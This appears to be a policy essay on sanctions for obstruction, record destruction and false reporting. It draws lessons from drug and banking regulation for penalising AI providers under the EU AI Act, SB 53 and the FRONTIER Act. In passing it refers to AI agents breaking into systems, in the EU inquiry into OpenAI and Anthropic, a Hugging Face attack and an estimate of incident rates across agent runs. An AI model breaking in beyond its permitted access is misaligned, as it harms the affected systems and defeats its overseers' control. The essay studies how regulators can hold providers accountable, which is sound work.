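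- **Limiting:** the company stops production for the length of the visit, hands over only some of the records, or prevents inspectors from taking photographs.
- **Refusing:** staff lock the door or do not answer it.

A company has a defence if it can reasonably explain why it delayed or refused access. For example, it may keep an inspector out of a sterile room until the inspector has put on the right clothing. Nippon Fine Chemical, a Japanese maker of drug ingredients, had a much weaker case. According to the FDA's 2016 warning letter, its employees stood shoulder to shoulder to keep an inspector away from part of the laboratory.

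The FDA cannot force its way into a factory in Japan, but it can stop the factory's products at the American border. It does this with an import alert, which lets officials detain shipments from a listed company without testing them. One alert is for foreign drug plants that refuse inspection. A company generally has to let the inspectors in to get off the list.

This makes refusing an inspection a bad choice, even for a plant with terrible records. The plant might lose the American market after an inspection, but refusing one is certain to put that market at risk. The penalty also lasts until the company gives in, so a rich company cannot keep its secrets by paying a fine.

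Companies that lie face another sanction, the Application Integrity Policy. The FDA adopted it in 1991, after a scandal in which makers of generic drugs faked data and bribed agency staff. If the FDA finds a pattern of conduct that raises significant doubts about a company's data, it can stop reviewing the company's applications to sell drugs. The company then has to identify the people responsible, remove them from any role affecting the data, and hire an outside consultant to audit its applications. The FDA applied the policy to one of Ranbaxy's plants in 2009.

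The company has to show that its data are reliable, so the FDA does not have to prove that each application is false. Review stops for accurate applications as well as false ones, which gives a company with 20 drugs awaiting approval a strong reason not to cheat on one.

Losing market access can also hurt patients. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found bags of torn records at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in India and learned that an employee had poured acid on some of them. Intas stopped production. The plant had supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, and hospitals ran short of it in 2023. To avoid such shortages, the FDA has exempted some scarce medicines from import alerts. A company whose product nobody can replace therefore has less reason to fear losing market access, and some AI providers may soon be in that position.

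### From a written finding to prison

Bank regulators usually start with something much milder.

| Step | What happens | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Examiners describe the problem in writing and the bank must fix it | No |
| Lower rating | The bank may pay more for deposit insurance and need permission for major transactions | No |
| Informal agreement | The directors promise repairs in writing | No |
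| Formal order | The agency requires repairs or forbids a practice, and can enforce the order in court | Usually |
| Fine | In the worst cases, up to $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever is less, before adjustment for inflation | Usually |
| Removal | The agency bars a person from working in banking | Usually |
| Takeover | The government appoints someone to run the bank or close it | Yes |

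Regulators can skip steps, and they can put a bank that refuses an examination straight into receivership, the last step. Federal law lists hiding records, or refusing to show them to an examiner, among the grounds for appointing a receiver. Like the drug rule, this applies even if nobody has shown that the records contain anything bad.

Removing bankers from their jobs penalizes people whom a fine on the company would not. To remove someone, the agency has to show three things: that the person broke the law, breached a duty or ran the bank unsafely; that this harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the person; and that the person was dishonest or showed a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A banned banker can't simply move to another bank, and breaking the ban is a crime.

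Under 18 U.S.C. 1005, anyone who makes a false entry in a bank's records to deceive its officers or an examiner can go to prison for up to 30 years. Under 18 U.S.C. 1517, corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five years. The second law can apply even when the records are true but someone hides them, as Keystone's managers did when they had theirs buried.

No equivalent of the ban or of section 1517 applies to AI developers, but more general American laws do. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation by up to 20. Prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so these laws work better against destroying files than against giving vague answers.

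### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their deposits. When it failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review, which came out on 28 April 2023. Examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses well before the failure:

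- In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash.
- In May 2022 they issued three more, on weak oversight by the directors, poor risk management and ineffective internal audit.
- In August 2022 they lowered the bank's overall rating to 3 and started preparing an informal agreement.
- In November 2022 they told the bank that they would issue a finding on how it modelled the risk from rising interest rates.

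The informal agreement was still unfinished seven months later, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Managers had known about the problems for more than a year and had faced little penalty for leaving them unsolved.

The review blamed the supervisors as well as the bank. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Examiners had rated the bank's liquidity as satisfactory even though they had found problems with it. With more than 30 findings open at once, managers could appear to be making progress by closing the easy ones.

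One remedy is to set the penalty for a missed deadline in advance. American banking law already takes this approach to capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses, by requiring regulators to tighten restrictions as capital falls. An automatic penalty works only if the measure that triggers it is accurate. The rule did nothing at Silicon Valley Bank because the official measure of capital left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds the bank had not sold, nearly as much as its entire equity.

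Checking whether a provider has missed a repair deadline should be easier than measuring a bank's capital. If a provider promises to store its agents' logs on a separate system by 1 June, an official can check on 2 June whether it has. The regulator could state in the original finding that a missed date will lead to a public order, and that a second missed date will lead to limits on what the provider may run. It would need to allow extensions, because some repairs prove harder than expected, but someone would have to sign each one and give a reason.

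### What Article 101 says

Accounts of the EU's fines disagree about the most a provider can pay for not answering a request. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the law, contains no such lower ceiling. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for any of the following:

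- breaking the rules for general-purpose models
- failing to answer a request for information under Article 91, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation
- failing to carry out measures that the Commission has requested

The lower figure seems to come from Article 99(5) of the Act, which doesn't set the fines for model providers. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives 1% or €7.5 million as the maximum under that article for misleading national authorities or the private bodies that certify AI systems.

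The maximum fine for lying to the AI Office is therefore the same as for the breach a lie might conceal. This is better than a lower maximum, which would make it cheaper to hide a breach than to admit it, but it does not account for the chance that a lie goes undetected. The article also leaves unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider 3% for a breach and another 3% for hiding it.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can charge a provider for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting the amount, but gives no rate. Without a daily charge, a provider that has already missed a deadline has less reason to hurry, although the Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when setting a fine.

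A provider would find it hard to avoid a fine by waiting. The European Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose one, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the procedural rules. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The rules also let the Commission reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information.

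The Commission has punished companies for obstruction under other laws. In 2014, when Facebook sought approval to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion, it misled the Commission about whether it could match users' accounts across the two services. The Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017, less than 1% of the purchase price, and Facebook kept WhatsApp. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission has also reached a preliminary view that the shopping site Temu failed to answer several requests and to cooperate with an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025. That case concerns foreign subsidies, and it shows that the Commission will treat obstruction as an offence in its own right.

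The Commission has not fined any model provider under the AI Act. In early December 2026 it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open the first formal cases that month, or the decision could slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relying on a Bloomberg story). Any fine would come later, because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Commission also cannot yet fine providers over some older models, because providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

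### Taking a model off the market

The Commission has a stronger sanction under the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may ask a provider to:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

These are requests under the article, but a provider that ignores one can face a fine. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. If the provider of an advanced model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter. A binding promise with a deadline would avoid some of what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank, if officials check that the provider keeps it.

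The Commission could arguably withdraw a model simply because its provider refused to let evaluators in, since Article 93 requires an evaluation only for the second measure. But unlike American drug law, Article 93 does not treat refusal as proof of a violation. A court would probably want the Commission to explain why a fine was not enough, particularly if thousands of businesses relied on the model.

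### The American penalties

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. It applies to large developers that fail to publish a required document or report an incident, make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or break their own safety framework. The law does not say that each day counts as a new violation.

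The FRONTIER Act would also set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The penalty would apply to a very large developer that denied its assessor access, among other violations. But the list of punishable violations in the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives surprisingly omits the duties to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years and to show unredacted material to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General on request. A developer that threw away the evidence behind an assessment would not face this penalty unless it had also broken another rule.

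The bill sets much heavier penalties for defying an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use, and breaking the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the Secretary could issue a final order only after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Refusing to answer questions would not be enough to justify one, so a developer might benefit from withholding records that would support such a finding.

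The bill would also restrict states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. If it overrode SB 53, a federal penalty that grew each day would replace California's smaller one.

### The arithmetic for a large provider

The table assumes a provider with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, and one violation lasting a year. It treats a dollar as equal to a euro to keep the sums simple.

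| Sanction | Calculation | Most it could cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | One violation | 1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, refusing an assessor | 1 million × 365 | 365 million |
| AI Act, Article 101 | 3% × 20 billion | 600 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | 10 million × 365 | 3.65 billion |
| Loss of the EU market | 25% × 20 billion | 5 billion in sales |

The provider takes in about €55 million a day, or $1 million in less than half an hour. If answering its assessor would delay a major release by a month, paying the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would look cheap. Prosecutors might argue that each withheld record was a separate violation, and if a court agreed, the cost would rise quickly.

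The maximum EU fine equals about 44 days of the provider's European sales. Losing the market for a year would cost it more than eight times as much in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, because the provider would also spend less on computing, but even at half of the lost sales it would be €2.5 billion.

Growth weakens the European fine further, because the ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover and AI companies' sales can more than double in a year. If this provider's turnover had been €8 billion the year before, the maximum fine would be €240 million, or 1.2% of its current sales.

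Losing market access is therefore the more persuasive threat when a model is on sale. It has little effect when only the provider's staff use the model, as with the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, because there are no sales to stop. For those models, a regulator would need the power to limit internal use when a provider refuses to explain what a model has done. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could at least ask a court to order compliance, and judges can keep raising the fines on a company that disobeys a court order.

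### Should a regulator presume the worst?

If the records are missing, the regulator may not know whether there was a breach to punish. Courts have long dealt with this problem. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Since the goldsmith did not produce the stones, the judge told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality and to set the damages accordingly.

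A similar presumption would stop an AI provider from gaining by losing its records, just as the SEC's penalties stop stockbrokers from gaining by failing to keep their messages.

But the goldsmith had the jewel, while a provider may have lost its logs in a server failure. Since 2015, a US federal judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from its opponent. The rule changed partly because companies, afraid of being punished for accidental losses, were storing enormous amounts of useless data.

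Presuming the worst can also produce absurd results. In the invented reply to the AI Office about 200,000 agent runs, a testing firm had deleted the records of 10,000, and presuming the worst would mean counting all of those as break-ins. But counting none would reward the deletion. A better estimate comes from the 40,000 runs with only transcripts, where the evidence was consistent with up to about 125 incidents, or 0.3%. At that rate, the 10,000 runs would contain about 31 incidents. The regulator could use that figure until the provider produced a better one, unless it suspected that someone had deleted the records because of what they showed.

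Whether the presumption is fair also depends on what the regulator uses it for. A drug company that loses part of a batch record may have to hold the batch back, even if nobody accuses it of making bad tablets. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to rely on a safety test whose transcripts were missing, and make the provider run it again. That seems fair even when the loss was an accident, because it protects the public and an honest provider loses only time and money. But fining the provider as though the test had failed should require evidence that somebody destroyed the transcripts on purpose.

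Banking law shows how a penalty can distinguish between mistakes and lies. It sets three levels of daily fine for a late or false call report, again before adjustment for inflation:

- up to $2,000 for an accidental error, if the bank had reasonable procedures to prevent it
- up to $20,000 for other failures
- up to $1 million, or 1% of the bank's assets if that is less, for a report that the bank knew was false or filed with reckless disregard for the truth

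The bank has to prove that an error was accidental, and the highest penalty is 500 times the lowest. A bank that discovers a mistake therefore has a strong reason to admit it before anyone decides it was deliberate.

AI law is less consistent. Article 101 requires intent or negligence, so a careful provider with an unavoidable gap should escape a fine. But the maximum fine is the same for a careless omission as for a deliberate lie. The FRONTIER Act protects reasonable, good-faith mistakes in the reports developers publish when they release a model, but not material omissions in the response to an assessor's report, where an engineer might well leave something out by accident.

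Neither text promises a lower penalty to a provider that reports its own gap. American aviation has had such a promise since the 1970s. Pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it within ten days to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licences. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and pilots cannot use it repeatedly to excuse careless flying. An AI provider that discovered a month of missing logs could get similar protection if it reported the gap before the regulator asked for the logs.
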